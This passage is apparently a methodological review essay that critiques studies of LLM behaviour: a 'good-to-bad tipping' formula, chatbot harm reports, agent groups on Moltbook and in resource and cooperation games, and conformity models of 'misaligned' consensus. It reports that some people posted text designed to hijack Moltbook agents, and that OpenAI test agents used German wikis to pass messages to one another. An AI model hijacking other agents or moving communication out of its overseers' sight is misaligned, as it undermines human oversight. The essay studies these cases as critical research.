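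They also describe the formula as having no free parameters, but the modeller still chooses the phrases and the layer from which to take the vectors. An earlier version of the work, Johnson and Huo's *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (February 2026), shows that both choices affect the results. Vectors from the first layer gave wrong predictions, so Johnson and Huo used the second-to-last layer. When they resampled the six phrases in each set, the uncertainty interval for x included zero for many combinations of model and question.

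### Clusters that the formula does not use

Only the first of the six tests examines fusion and fission directly. Johnson and Huo passed 65 tokens through Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. Five tokens came from a question about whether the Earth is flat, and the other 60 came from the desirable and undesirable phrases. They linked any two tokens whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, then measured the share of tokens in the largest cluster. That share was 18 per cent at the input, 97 per cent after one layer, 48 per cent at layer 8, 100 per cent from layer 17 to layer 28, and 23 per cent at the end.

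Meanwhile, x grew to between 327 and 405 times its early size for three contested questions, and to 25 times for a factual control, "What is the capital of France?" These ratios are hard to interpret because x starts close to zero. x is also a product of two vectors, so it would grow 400-fold if every vector became 20 times as long, even if no vector changed direction. The smaller growth for the control suggests that length doesn't explain all of the growth, but there was only one control.

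The formula for n* doesn't include the size of the largest cluster, so correct forecasts would support the idea that B and D compete, but not the comparison with herds and shoals.

The blog post *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?* tests a different theory of token clustering. It reports clusters in all seven trained models and none in an untrained one. But a quantity that should always rise under the proposed mechanism fell somewhere in every model. The post's conclusions cover only the vectors inside the model, not its output.

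### Nineteen out of 21

The second test comes closest to an ordinary forecast. Johnson and Huo asked seven models three loaded questions: whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. For each of the 21 combinations of model and question, the formula predicted either an immediate or a delayed shift. It was right in 19, or 90 per cent. If each prediction had a 50 per cent chance of being right, the probability of getting at least 19 right would be about 1 in 9,000.

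A coin toss is the wrong baseline when one outcome is much more common than the other. In the February version, which covered six of the seven models, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases, but always guessing "immediate" would have been right in 13. If the cases were independent, a method only as accurate as always guessing "immediate" would get 16 or more right about 9 per cent of the time. The seventh model added three cases, so always guessing "immediate" would now be right in between 13 and 16 of 21.

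The cases are not independent either. There were only three questions, all seven models shared the same phrases for each, and the models come from only three families. If one set of phrases happens to suit its question, the formula may be right for all seven models on that question. A better test would use many more questions, about half of them with delayed shifts.

The definition of an observed shift is also a problem. To predict an immediate shift, Johnson and Huo let the model generate one token, then check whether the text's dot product with D is at least as large as its dot product with B. According to the February methods, they record an observed shift at the first token where the same comparison holds. If the scoring worked exactly as described, prediction and observation would always agree about whether a shift was immediate, so the reported misses must come from some further detail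 of the scoring. The comparison also doesn't show that the text itself became undesirable.

For that, they had another language model, Claude, label every sentence the six smaller models produced, and they checked the labels by hand. The labels agreed with the vectors in 16 of 18 cases. Both disagreements were false alarms caused by negation, since "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat". But the undesirable label also covered off-topic and degenerate text, which small models without chat training often produce. Agreement on such text is weak evidence that the formula can detect dangerous advice.

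### Robustness checks and matched patterns

The third test is whether the mechanism still works in a full transformer layer, the repeated unit of these models. Johnson and Huo built 50 such layers with random weights. The output shifted after 5.1 steps on average, while the simplified theory gave four. However, the random weights only slightly disturbed a layer that otherwise left the attention calculation almost unchanged. The result therefore shows that the approximation tolerates small changes, but trained weights may be very different.

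In the fourth test, Johnson and Huo modelled the movement of x with an equation that includes random noise and can produce steady, intermittent, complex or noisy behaviour. They then raised the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random. Pythia-12B's answers to a flat-Earth prompt went through the four kinds of behaviour in that order. Llama 3.1 70B's answers were instead intermittent and complex at the lowest temperatures, then steady, then noisy, then complex again. Johnson and Huo count this as support too, because noise can make steady behaviour reappear. An equation that allows both sequences is hard to refute, and text would become more random at higher temperatures whether or not the equation was right.

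The fifth test uses two reports by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. One found harmful content in 53 per cent of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to high-risk prompts. The other tested ten chatbots with users who seemed to be planning violence, and harmful response rates ranged from 31 per cent for Claude to 100 per cent for Perplexity. Johnson and Huo match parts of their formula to features of the reports, such as the differences in harm rates between topics and the increasing severity of harmful answers as conversations went on.

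They made these matches after the reports appeared, and could not calculate x because they had no access to the chatbots' internal vectors. Almost any account of chatbot failures would allow for the features they matched, a case of equifinality. They did calculate x for eight of the report's case-study prompts, using Pythia-12B instead of ChatGPT, and it had the predicted sign each time. But all eight prompts were examples of harm, so a rule that always predicts harm would have scored just as well.

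### What the April 2025 prediction committed to

A dated prediction is valuable because its makers can't have adjusted it to data that did not yet exist. This is true only of what they wrote down, such as the predicted outcome, how to measure it and what result would count as a failure.

Johnson and Huo say they posted their formula and its predictions in April 2025, eleven months before Stanford researchers released a suitable collection of chat logs. They list three predictions: a larger share of earlier undesirable content makes the next shift happen sooner and matters more than the length of the conversation; an undesirable message from the user is a strong trigger; and a chatbot whose output has become undesirable tends to stay that way.

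The abstract they posted in 2025 describes a different situation, a shift partway through one response. It doesn't mention multi-turn conversations, the user's previous message or a comparison with length. George Washington University's press notice that May, *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI*, attributes the shift to attention stretched too thin. In September, *The physics of AI hallucination* (Hunter, 2025) described the equation as an estimate of how many accurate tokens a model will produce before it goes wrong.

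The direction of the first prediction follows from the geometry. Replacing one desirable item in an average of T items with an undesirable one raises x by the squared distance between D and B, divided by T, which is always positive. It is less obvious that length should be unimportant. In the delayed case, desirable content pushes the output towards D as it accumulates, and an explanation based on overstretched attention also suggests that length should matter.

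The statistical test required many decisions that nobody could have made in April 2025. Moore, Anthis and colleagues developed the 28 message labels while studying the logs (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026). Johnson and Huo then had to decide which labels counted as undesirable and which predictors to include in their regression. The early date therefore supports the claim that they forecast the general idea, that undesirable content leads to more of it, but not the detailed pattern they later tested.

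### Nineteen people and three odds ratios

The logs come from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm linked to chatbots. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the data can't be used to test whether the formula separates harmful conversations from ordinary ones. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed with the human majority 78 per cent of the time on a validation sample. The model had already marked half the messages in that sample as matches.

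Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies from 3,278 conversations. The odds of an undesirable reply were 4.7 times as high for each one-unit increase in the earlier undesirable share (95 per cent interval 3.5 to 6.4), and 2.7 times as high if the user's previous message was undesirable (1.7 to 4.2). The length of the conversation so far made no clear difference (odds ratio 1.04, 0.92 to 1.17). Johnson and Huo acknowledge that this regression tests a behavioural consequence of the theory, not the geometry inside the model. None of the three predictors is calculated from C, B or D.

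With so many replies, the p-value for the first effect is about 3 × 10⁻²³. But the replies come from only 19 people, and the usual correction for repeated observations of the same person is unreliable with so few people.

Johnson and Huo argue that no competing account predicts the order of the three odds ratios. If chatbots simply deteriorated in long conversations, length should matter. If only the latest message mattered, it should have a larger odds ratio than the earlier share. If topics merely persisted, they say, those two odds ratios should be about equal.

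The order depends partly on the units. The user's previous message is either undesirable or not, while the earlier share ranges from 0 to 1. If one unit of the share means going from none to all, a rise of ten percentage points multiplies the odds by only 1.17. The share would have to rise by 64 points to match the effect of one undesirable message from the user.

The claim about persistent topics is also wrong. Suppose half of all conversations are about a delusion, and each message in them is undesirable with probability 0.6, whoever writes it. In the other half, the probability is 0.1. No message influences any other. An observer can still use the last four chatbot replies and the user's latest message to guess which kind of conversation this is, and therefore how likely the next message is to be undesirable.

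| Predictor | Odds ratio reported by Johnson and Huo | Odds ratio in the example, where nothing influences anything |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier undesirable share, from none to all | 4.7 (per unit) | 6 to 12 |
| User's previous message undesirable | 2.7 | 1.0 to 3.8 |
| Length of the conversation | 1.04 | no effect on average |

The example produces the same order, although its only mechanism is a topic that persists. The same order would also appear if some users were more prone to delusions than others.

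The null result for length doesn't rule out that replies get worse as a conversation goes on, either. If they do, the share of earlier replies that were undesirable also rises. In a regression that includes both length and this share, the coefficient on the share may then reflect an effect that began with length. Moore and colleagues found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, so length and content are closely connected in these logs.

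Johnson and Huo's evidence for their third prediction is more convincing. They shuffled the order of each conversation's labels 100 times and found that undesirable replies clustered together far more in the real order than in any shuffled one. Shuffling doesn't change the number of undesirable replies in each conversation, so fixed differences between conversations or users can't explain the clustering, though a topic that comes and goes within a conversation could. The labelling may also contribute, because the language model was given the three preceding messages with each one it labelled. The clustering is weak, with a correlation of 0.09 between one reply and the next.

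The natural baseline is to predict that the next reply will resemble the last few. To show that the formula adds anything, someone would have to calculate x at each turn in an open chat model and use it to forecast shifts better than this baseline does. A stronger test would be to edit earlier messages and check whether the replies change as the formula predicts.

### An outside test of the underlying theory

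Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, tested Huo and Johnson's earlier theory that treats attention as an interaction between magnetic spins. They took GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and calculated how strongly each of its 144 attention heads (the units that carry out attention) should favour the correct answer to each of 20 factual prompts. They then compared these values with the whole model's preferences.

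The strongest correlation among the 144 heads was −0.70, so that head tended to push against the model's final preference. Bhattacharjee and Lee present this as strong evidence for the theory. But if the heads were independent and none had any real relationship with the output, there would still be about a one in ten chance of finding a correlation that strong among 144 heads. Removing the head also made almost no difference on the prompt they tried, whereas removing a control head made the model's answer much worse. The study doesn't test the formula for n*.

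Huo and Johnson have since developed the theory further in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), but work by the same two physicists is not an independent replication.

### Seven agents and a shared resource

Johnson has also used the physics of group formation to study an actual group of agents. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource that can serve only C of them, such as a set of charging points. If no more than C agents try, those who tried win the round. If more try, the resource is overloaded and those who held back win.

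The agents run on small models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. Each model receives a list of how many agents tried in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and gives a probability for every possible next number. A separate program adds up the probabilities of the numbers from 0 to C. The result, L, is the model's estimate of the chance that there will be room. The program then calculates the probability that the agent tries:

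pL + (1 − p)(1 − L)

Here p is the agent's "disposition". An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

| Level | What decides the agents' behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1 | A coin toss with probability C/7, calculated without running a language model |
| 2 | Identical models with adapting dispositions, also calculated mathematically |
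| 3 | Forecasts from the different language models, with p fixed at 1 |
| 4 | The same forecasts, plus a rule that changes each agent's p |
| 5 | The same as level 4, plus a rule that sorts agents into "tribes" |

Level 1 had the fewest overloads when the resource was scarce, while levels 4 and 5 had almost none when it was plentiful. The curves crossed where C was about half the number of agents, and Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents. He concludes that the ratio of C to the number of agents determines whether sophistication helps or harms.

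However, the crossover doesn't depend on the language models. Johnson gave the seven agents starting dispositions spaced evenly from 0 to 1, so the average is one half. If all the agents have the same L, the expected number that try to use the resource is 3.5, whatever L is, because an opposite agent's tendency to avoid the resource cancels each follower's tendency to use it. Johnson reports that demand at level 5 did stay around three to four even when there was room for more.

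Agents that toss fair coins also have an average demand of 3.5. The table compares them with level 1, using the binomial distribution.

| Capacity C | Overload with coins set to C/7 (level 1) | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between C = 3 and C = 4, as Johnson's curves do. At C = 1, his level 5 agents overloaded the system 91.5 per cent of the time, close to the 94 per cent for fair coins. Johnson calls the crossover arithmetical but attributes it to whether the tribes fit within the capacity. The crossover also appears with fair coins, which have no tribes.

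The tribes also result in large part from the design. Johnson assigned each agent a disposition at the start, and the program moves agents towards others with similar dispositions. In the run he illustrates, the three agents that began with high values formed one tribe, the three with low values formed another, and the agent that began at 0.5 stayed alone. He acknowledges that the tribe mechanism is an external layer and that nobody knows whether such agents would form groups by themselves.

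Comparing levels 4 and 5 does show the effect of this rule. With 15 agents, adding it reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity ratio of 0.40 and increased them by 8.9 points at 0.67. To test what the language models contribute, Johnson could replace their forecasts with a random number or the average of recent demand and keep everything else the same. If the results hardly changed, they would be due to the rules rather than the models.

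His practical advice also depends on an unusual baseline. He recommends "identical cheap firmware" for a city with seven electric cars and two charging points. But level 1 works because its coins are set to C/7, so the cars would need to know the capacity and the number of competitors, which the agents at the other levels do not know. Overload is also an incomplete measure of success, since the system would never be overloaded if no car tried to charge.

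The five levels change the rules around the models, not how capable the models are, so they don't test the claim in the title. Johnson reports that in a follow-up with Dhwanil Mori, more capable models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did worse than the small ones in the same game. This evidence is more relevant, but it comes from the same research group, and the large models differ from the small ones in much more than capability.

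## Matching aggregate patterns: Moltbook and cooperation games

In Johnson's resource game, replacing the seven language models with fair coin flips would have produced much the same crossover. Researchers can even more easily credit an aggregate pattern to the wrong cause outside the laboratory, where they don't control what agents see or how their owners set them up.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, provides an unusually large record of agent behavior outside the lab. As on Reddit, agents post in topic communities, comment on posts and on one another's comments, and vote. They run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own machines, and mostly act without supervision. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents from the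 platform's first eight months.

### Curves that look human

On Moltbook, as on human platforms, a few posts attract very large discussions and most attract almost none. Researchers often describe this distribution with a power law, in which the number of posts with x comments is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller exponent α means that very large discussions are more common. With the Moltbook value of 2.22, about 6 per cent of the posts with at least 100 comments would have at least 1,000, compared with about 16 per cent for a value of 1.8, which is typical of Reddit.

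| Pattern | Exponent on Moltbook | Exponent on human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per post | 2.22 | 1.7 to 1.9 (Reddit) |
| Subscribers per community | 2.40 | 1.86 (Reddit) |
| Growth of upvotes with number of comments | 0.79 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Growth of direct replies with number of comments | 1.03 | about 1 (Reddit) |
| Decline of a post's fractional growth with age | −1.23 | about −1 (Twitter) |

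Moltbook differs most clearly from Reddit in how upvotes grow with comments. A post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes on Reddit, but only about six times as many on Moltbook. The cause is still unknown. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out four explanations: downvotes, votes that stop arriving before comments do, the author's standing, and contentious subjects. A general reluctance to vote wouldn't explain the difference either, because it would reduce upvotes by the same factor on every post, so upvotes would still grow in proportion to comments (an exponent of 1).

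Two of the similarities are weaker evidence than they look. One is that depth (the longest chain of replies) and width (the most comments at any one level) are inversely related, after adjusting for discussion size, both in human discussions and on Moltbook. A branching process in which each comment attracts one reply on average would also produce this relation, but a discussion four times as large would be twice as deep and twice as wide. On Moltbook, it is only about 1.15 times as deep but 4.6 times as wide. The inverse relation holds there because discussions hardly get deeper as they grow.

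The attention result has a similar problem. De Marzo and colleagues measured the fraction by which a post's comment count grew in each half-hour, and found that it fell roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the post's age. They interpret this to mean that a ten-hour-old post receives comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. But the fraction would fall in the same way if attention never faded and comments arrived at a constant rate, because the total keeps growing. At ten comments an hour, a post goes from 10 comments to 15 in the half-hour after its first hour, a rise of 50 per cent, and from 100 to 105 in the half-hour after its tenth hour, a rise of 5 per cent.

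Most Moltbook posts became inactive within hours, so attention did fade. But we can't conclude from an exponent near −1 on this measure that agents and people lose interest in the same way. Matching more such patterns would help only if rival explanations failed to produce them.

### Comparing the network with a shuffled copy

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) studies Moltbook's first three and a half days. Activity was heavy-tailed, and the average pair of agents was only 2.91 reply links apart. Holtz argues that neither finding is evidence of social interaction, because many kinds of network have these properties. A sparse network with a few long-range links has short paths whatever the links represent. There were few direct signs of conversation, since 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply and only 20 per cent of reply links ran in both directions, compared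 with 30 to 70 per cent on some human networks.

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, 2026) fitted an exponent of 1.53 to the number of agents that had commented on each agent's posts, though a pure power law did not fit the data perfectly. They suggest that several typical features of social networks may come from basic mechanisms of interaction rather than anything specific to people. If so, finding these features on Moltbook is weak evidence of how its agents make decisions.

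Researchers can compare a network with randomised versions of itself to find which features need further explanation. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) does this for 17,417 agents and 161,320 reply links. If A replied to B and C replied to D, a swap makes A reply to D and C reply to B. After many swaps, each agent has different partners but the same number of incoming and outgoing links. Any feature that also appears in the randomised networks follows from these link counts.

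The share of agents in the largest connected part of the network was preserved when the network was shuffled, so it is not evidence about whom agents choose to answer. Compared with the shuffled networks, the real network had more clustering, stronger separation between communities, and a stronger tendency for well-connected agents to link to poorly connected ones.

These differences show that unequal activity isn't the whole explanation, but not what the rest is. For example, shuffling ignores time. Agents active on the same day saw the same posts and replied to the same authors, which could create clusters even if no agent preferred another. Two of Hou and Ji's results also conflict. They found more clustering than in the shuffled networks, which should mean more triangles, but they also found fewer of nearly every kind of connected trio, including triangles. They counted the trios in a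 random sample of 5,000 agents, so counting them in the whole network might resolve the conflict.

### One checklist for every agent

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, asked whether Moltbook's features serve the same purpose as they do on human sites. Over the first 40 days, 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts, and 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes. In 85.6 per cent of discussions, no comment received a reply. De Marzo and colleagues found that this was true of only 13 per cent of discussions, but they counted only discussions with at least 25 comments, and the typical discussion has two participants.

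Zerhoudi and colleagues also found a common cause for much of the agents' behaviour. Moltbook's agents regularly fetch the same checklist from its server and work through it. Archived copies of the platform's instruction files show six changes in the 40 days, and the researchers compared activity before and after each one. When Moltbook limited new agents' activity on 8 February, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist to tell agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 per cent.

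These comparisons have no control group, and other things were changing on the platform at the same time, so the size of each effect is uncertain. But the instructions clearly affected patterns that a reader might credit to social behaviour. Every posting example in the files named the same community, m/general, and 63 per cent of all posts went there. De Marzo and colleagues excluded m/general and four other default communities from their analysis of community sizes.

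### Who was writing?

Nobody knows how much of this the agents did on their own. The security firm Wiz, whose investigation De Marzo and colleagues cite, found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded that there were no bot farms because nearly all of the 106,916 linked accounts they examined on the social network X had exactly one agent. This doesn't rule out bot farms, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71 per cent of those examined had a default picture and no biography.

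*When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people bypassed the check meant to admit only agents, then posted spam and text designed to hijack other agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) warns that apparent communities may be the work of human-controlled bot farms, and treats regular gaps between an agent's posts as a sign that the agent is running on its own schedule. But irregular gaps don't reliably indicate human control. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents, counting comments as well as posts. Yet a quarter of these agents' actions came within a second of the previous one, which is too fast for a person.

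Copied text also distorts the statistics. In Holtz's data, 34.1 per cent of messages were exact duplicates, and seven templates accounted for 16.1 per cent of all messages. De Marzo and colleagues removed posts that bots had flooded with comments. Those posts were 0.8 per cent of the total but held about half of the stored comments, so the results could depend heavily on the rule for removing them.

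Most early studies covered days or weeks, and some early patterns did not last. The number of comments per post followed a clean power law during the launch, but over eight months a lognormal distribution, which has less extreme top values, fitted better. Comparisons with people are also indirect, because they usually rely on published figures from other platforms and years. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) identifies the lack of a matching human sample as its most important gap.

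### Influence or similarity

Even a complete and authentic record of posts would not show that agents influence one another. Suppose half the agents were told by their owners to promote cryptocurrency and do so in 40 per cent of their posts, while the other agents mention it in 10 per cent. If agents reply only to others in their own group, those whose contacts often mention cryptocurrency will mention it four times as often as the rest, even though no agent has influenced another. Knowing who posted first doesn't help either, as the earlier example of preset switching times showed.

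On Moltbook, owners' instructions, the common checklist and the language models themselves all make agents similar. The public record includes no randomised experiment that could separate these causes from agents' influence on each other, and it doesn't show what each agent had read.

Better evidence comes from a smaller episode in May and June 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing discovered they could edit some small German wikis and used them to pass questions and answers to one another. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, reconstructed what each agent could have seen before it wrote: the page it edited and a list of the latest edits. They analysed 1,201 usernames, most active for only a few hours.

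Agents chose pages roughly in proportion to each page's share of the last 100 edits. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier authors, agents chose those with ten recent edits about eight times as often as those with one. The number of earlier authors made little difference when pages had similar numbers of recent edits.

This leads to a simple model in which a newcomer creates a page 26 per cent of the time and otherwise picks a random line from the last 100 edits. De Marzo and colleagues took the 26 per cent and each agent's number of edits from the record, but didn't fit the model to the number of authors per page. In the model, 2.8 per cent of pages attract at least 20 authors, compared with 3.1 per cent on the wiki. The heavy tail alone could not have identified the mechanism, because a model in which newcomers choose pages for their popularity can also produce one.

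Similarity could still explain the choice of pages. Agents with the same task arrived at about the same time, and each needed the page about its own task. A page's share of recent edits would then reflect how many current agents had the task it covered, and newcomers would choose pages in the same proportions without copying anyone.

The evidence from wording is better because some of the choices had little to do with the task. For example, agents had coined both "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test, and an agent that saw only "#4" on its page wrote "R4" just 5 per cent of the time. According to the abstract, each model has one free parameter, but the wording model has two for each of 17 conventions.

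### The right average from the wrong players

In a laboratory, researchers can compare individuals as well as groups. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large 2012 experiment with language-model agents in place of people. Here the agents are the model and people are the system being modeled, but the validation problem is the same.

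In each round, a player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the choice applies to all its neighbours. Two cooperators earn 7 points each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 10 and the cooperator gets nothing. If both defect, neither gets anything. The prompt replaced the two actions with colours to make the language model less likely to recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also described each agent's neighbours as human and listed their last choices and earnings.

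The players occupied either a lattice, where 625 players had four neighbours each, or an uneven network, where 604 players had between two and 16 neighbours. In a control version of each, the connections changed every round.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran nine language models on the lattice and kept a version of Llama 4 because its cooperation level was closest to that of people. The group-level match on the lattice is therefore a result of calibration, not an independent test. The other three conditions were not used to choose the model, but they had the same game and the same source of human data.

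Cooperation among the agents fell at first and then levelled off, as it did among people. In the fixed networks, it was similar on the lattice and the uneven network. The root mean squared error was between 8 and 11 percentage points. The table shows how the individuals compared. Its last column gives the error in the agents' probability of cooperating again after they had just cooperated, given how many neighbours had cooperated.

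| Condition | Average cooperation, people / agents | Standard deviation between individuals, people / agents | Error in the response after cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% / 29.1% | 17.0 / 6.9 points | 39.7 points |
| Uneven network | 40.5% / 31.4% | 15.8 / 14.8 points | 35.5 points |
| Lattice, changing connections | 29.2% / 23.8% | 20.9 / 4.7 points | 34.1 points |
| Uneven network, changing connections | 32.2% / 36.1% | 20.9 / 8.9 points | 21.7 points |

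In three of the four conditions, the agents were far more alike than people were. Their responses to neighbours were also very different from people's. On the lattice, the response after defecting sloped in the opposite direction.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also simulated players who ignored their neighbours and cooperated at random with the average human probability. In three conditions, these players matched the distribution of individual human cooperation rates better than the language-model agents did, although using the human average gave them an advantage.

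The researchers then replaced some of the agents on the lattice with random players, which chose each action half the time. The error in the group's trajectory was smallest, at 4.9 points, when 60 per cent of the players were random. It was 9.8 points when none were. One likely reason is that the errors cancelled out, since random players cooperate more often than people do and the agents cooperated less. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues use 20 per cent random players in their main illustration and don't present the mixture as a way to make the agents human-like. Itkin's Llama groups showed the reverse pattern, in which better predictions of individuals came with worse forecasts of the group.

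An aggregate match can justify forecasting the same aggregate under the same conditions. Someone could reasonably try the 60 per cent mixture to predict how much a similar group of people will cooperate in the same game, and its mistakes about individuals might not matter. But it would poorly predict the effect of changing the rewards. Suppose a new reward would raise cooperation by 20 points among both people and the language-model agents. The random players would not respond, so the mixture would predict a rise of only about 8 points.

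On Moltbook, the distribution of post lifetimes was similar in all seven monthly samples, which is a reasonable basis for forecasting the next month's. The number of posts was much less stable. A forecast that continued the daily average from the last week of February would have been nearly twice the actual number in early March, after Moltbook rewrote the checklist.

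## Models offered as safety warnings: misaligned consensus and epidemics

A forecast of average cooperation can be useful even when it is off by a few points. Some researchers also want to use compact models to warn that a group of agents will settle on an opinion its members do not favour, or that unwanted behaviour will spread from one agent to the next. Such warnings concern a few unusual groups, often under conditions nobody has recorded yet.

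### Two stable states

De Marzo and colleagues designed their model of conformity for this purpose. It is the Curie-Weiss formula from the majority-following experiments, with βm replaced by β(m + h) to include the agents' own bias h, which is positive if they favour the first opinion. A large group stops shifting, on average, when

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. An agent that sees an even split then chooses the first opinion, which the agents favour, 60 per cent of the time. The equation has three solutions. Two are stable states, one at m = 0.97, where 49 of 50 agents hold the first opinion, and one at m = −0.93, where only about two do. The third, m = −0.20, is a tipping point. The group tends to drift towards the first opinion if more than 20 of the 50 agents hold it, and away from it if fewer do.

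A strong enough bias removes the unfavourable state. It exists only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2 this limit is 0.27, at which agents choose their favoured opinion 74 per cent of the time when they see an even split.

De Marzo and colleagues also calculate how many stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, are needed to change a group's opinion. In their example, a group of 50 ordinary agents keeps its favoured opinion if 14 stubborn agents oppose it, but switches if 15 do. If the stubborn agents then leave, the group keeps its new opinion, a dependence on the past that physicists call hysteresis. Six agents stubbornly supporting the favoured opinion would switch the group back.

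De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" if it settles on the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split. Their 100 pairs of opinions include coffee versus tea, so misalignment in this sense need not be harmful. Flint and colleagues also use the word narrowly. According to City St George's, a London university, they mean a mismatch between what agents prefer and what the group settles on, not a departure from human values. De Marzo and colleagues write that each member of a misaligned group would pass standard safety evaluations, but they did not run any.

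### Which predictions they checked

De Marzo and colleagues first checked the predicted boundary between opinion pairs that have an unfavourable stable state and pairs that don't. For each of nine language models, they took 20 random pairs and ran ten groups per pair, starting with 95 per cent of the agents holding the less favoured opinion. The boundary correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed with that opinion from those whose groups returned to the favoured one.

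They then added stubborn agents step by step to groups of 50 and recorded how many were present when the majority changed sides. These numbers clustered around the predicted ones. However, the program ran only 50 updates after each step before measuring. If an update means one agent's decision, as it does elsewhere in the paper, each agent reconsidered about once per step. Groups move slowly near a tipping point, so with more time, some might have changed sides with fewer stubborn agents.

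Both checks predict group outcomes from individual responses. But as with Baumann and Starnini's memoryless agents, success mainly confirms the measurements and the mathematics.

The claim that misaligned states can persist "indefinitely" is true only of infinitely large groups. In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, chance brings a misaligned group of 20 back to an even split after about 420 rounds on average. A group of 50 takes about 50,000 rounds.

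More than 60 per cent of opinion pairs had an unfavourable stable state for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. These figures don't measure how many groups would end up misaligned, because a group also has to start on the wrong side of the tipping point or be pushed there. Rewording the prompt changed β and h enough to move some pairs across the boundary. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, β stayed level or rose slightly while the bias weakened, so larger groups may be more vulnerable.

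The formula also treats all the other agents as equally persuasive. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted classic experiments in which a group gives an obviously wrong answer. Dolan reports that the models conformed more when told that the others were "scientists" or "judges" than when told they were "kids" or "chatbots". *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues) varied the number of opponents, their relative intelligence, and the length and style of their arguments. A limit expressed only as a number of stubborn agents omits the agents' identity, their intelligence and how they argue.

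### Biased consensus in debates

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applies a similar formula to small groups of agents that debate before deciding. In one test, ten agents running GPT-4.1 nano each proposed how to invest $10,000, read the other proposals and revised their own. In another, six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better, one written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. Both debates ran for seven rounds.

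Okawa measured bias as the share of money in US companies and as the judges' preference for their own model's answers. At low sampling temperatures, where a language model nearly always gives its most likely answer, groups reached a biased consensus within a round or two. The bias was weaker at higher temperatures.

In Okawa's model, the average opinion changes according to

next m = tanh[(λkm + h)/T]

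plus random noise. Here λ is each agent's conformity, k is the number of other agents it sees, and T is the sampling temperature. Strong consensus should appear once λk/T exceeds about 1.

But low temperature can produce near-unanimity without any debate. Suppose an agent answering alone chooses A 60 per cent of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1 it would choose A 98 per cent of the time, so a group of independent agents would almost all choose A. Agents answer alone in the first round, so the change after that round is better evidence of influence. Groups running Llama 3.1 405B did move towards unanimity in later rounds. But for the GPT models, the fitted λ was negative on a task about gender stereotypes, so even in Okawa's model, conformity can't explain their consensus on that task.

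De Marzo and colleagues' measurements also conflict with the threshold. If it held for their agents, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the pull of the majority to a fifth, but β hardly changed. Going from 20 to 500 agents would multiply the pull by about 25, but β rose slightly at most. The two studies may disagree because they used mostly different language models and different prompts. Another possible reason is that De Marzo and colleagues shuffled the list of opinions before every query. If a model almost always gives the same answer to a particular list, most of the randomness comes from the shuffling, which temperature doesn't affect.

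In the paper's best out-of-sample test, Okawa estimated the parameters from groups of three identical agents, then predicted what groups combining GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek would do. The predictions were close, and the mixed groups reached weaker consensus than the uniform ones. But averaging the results of the three uniform groups would also predict weaker consensus, and Okawa doesn't compare the model with that baseline.

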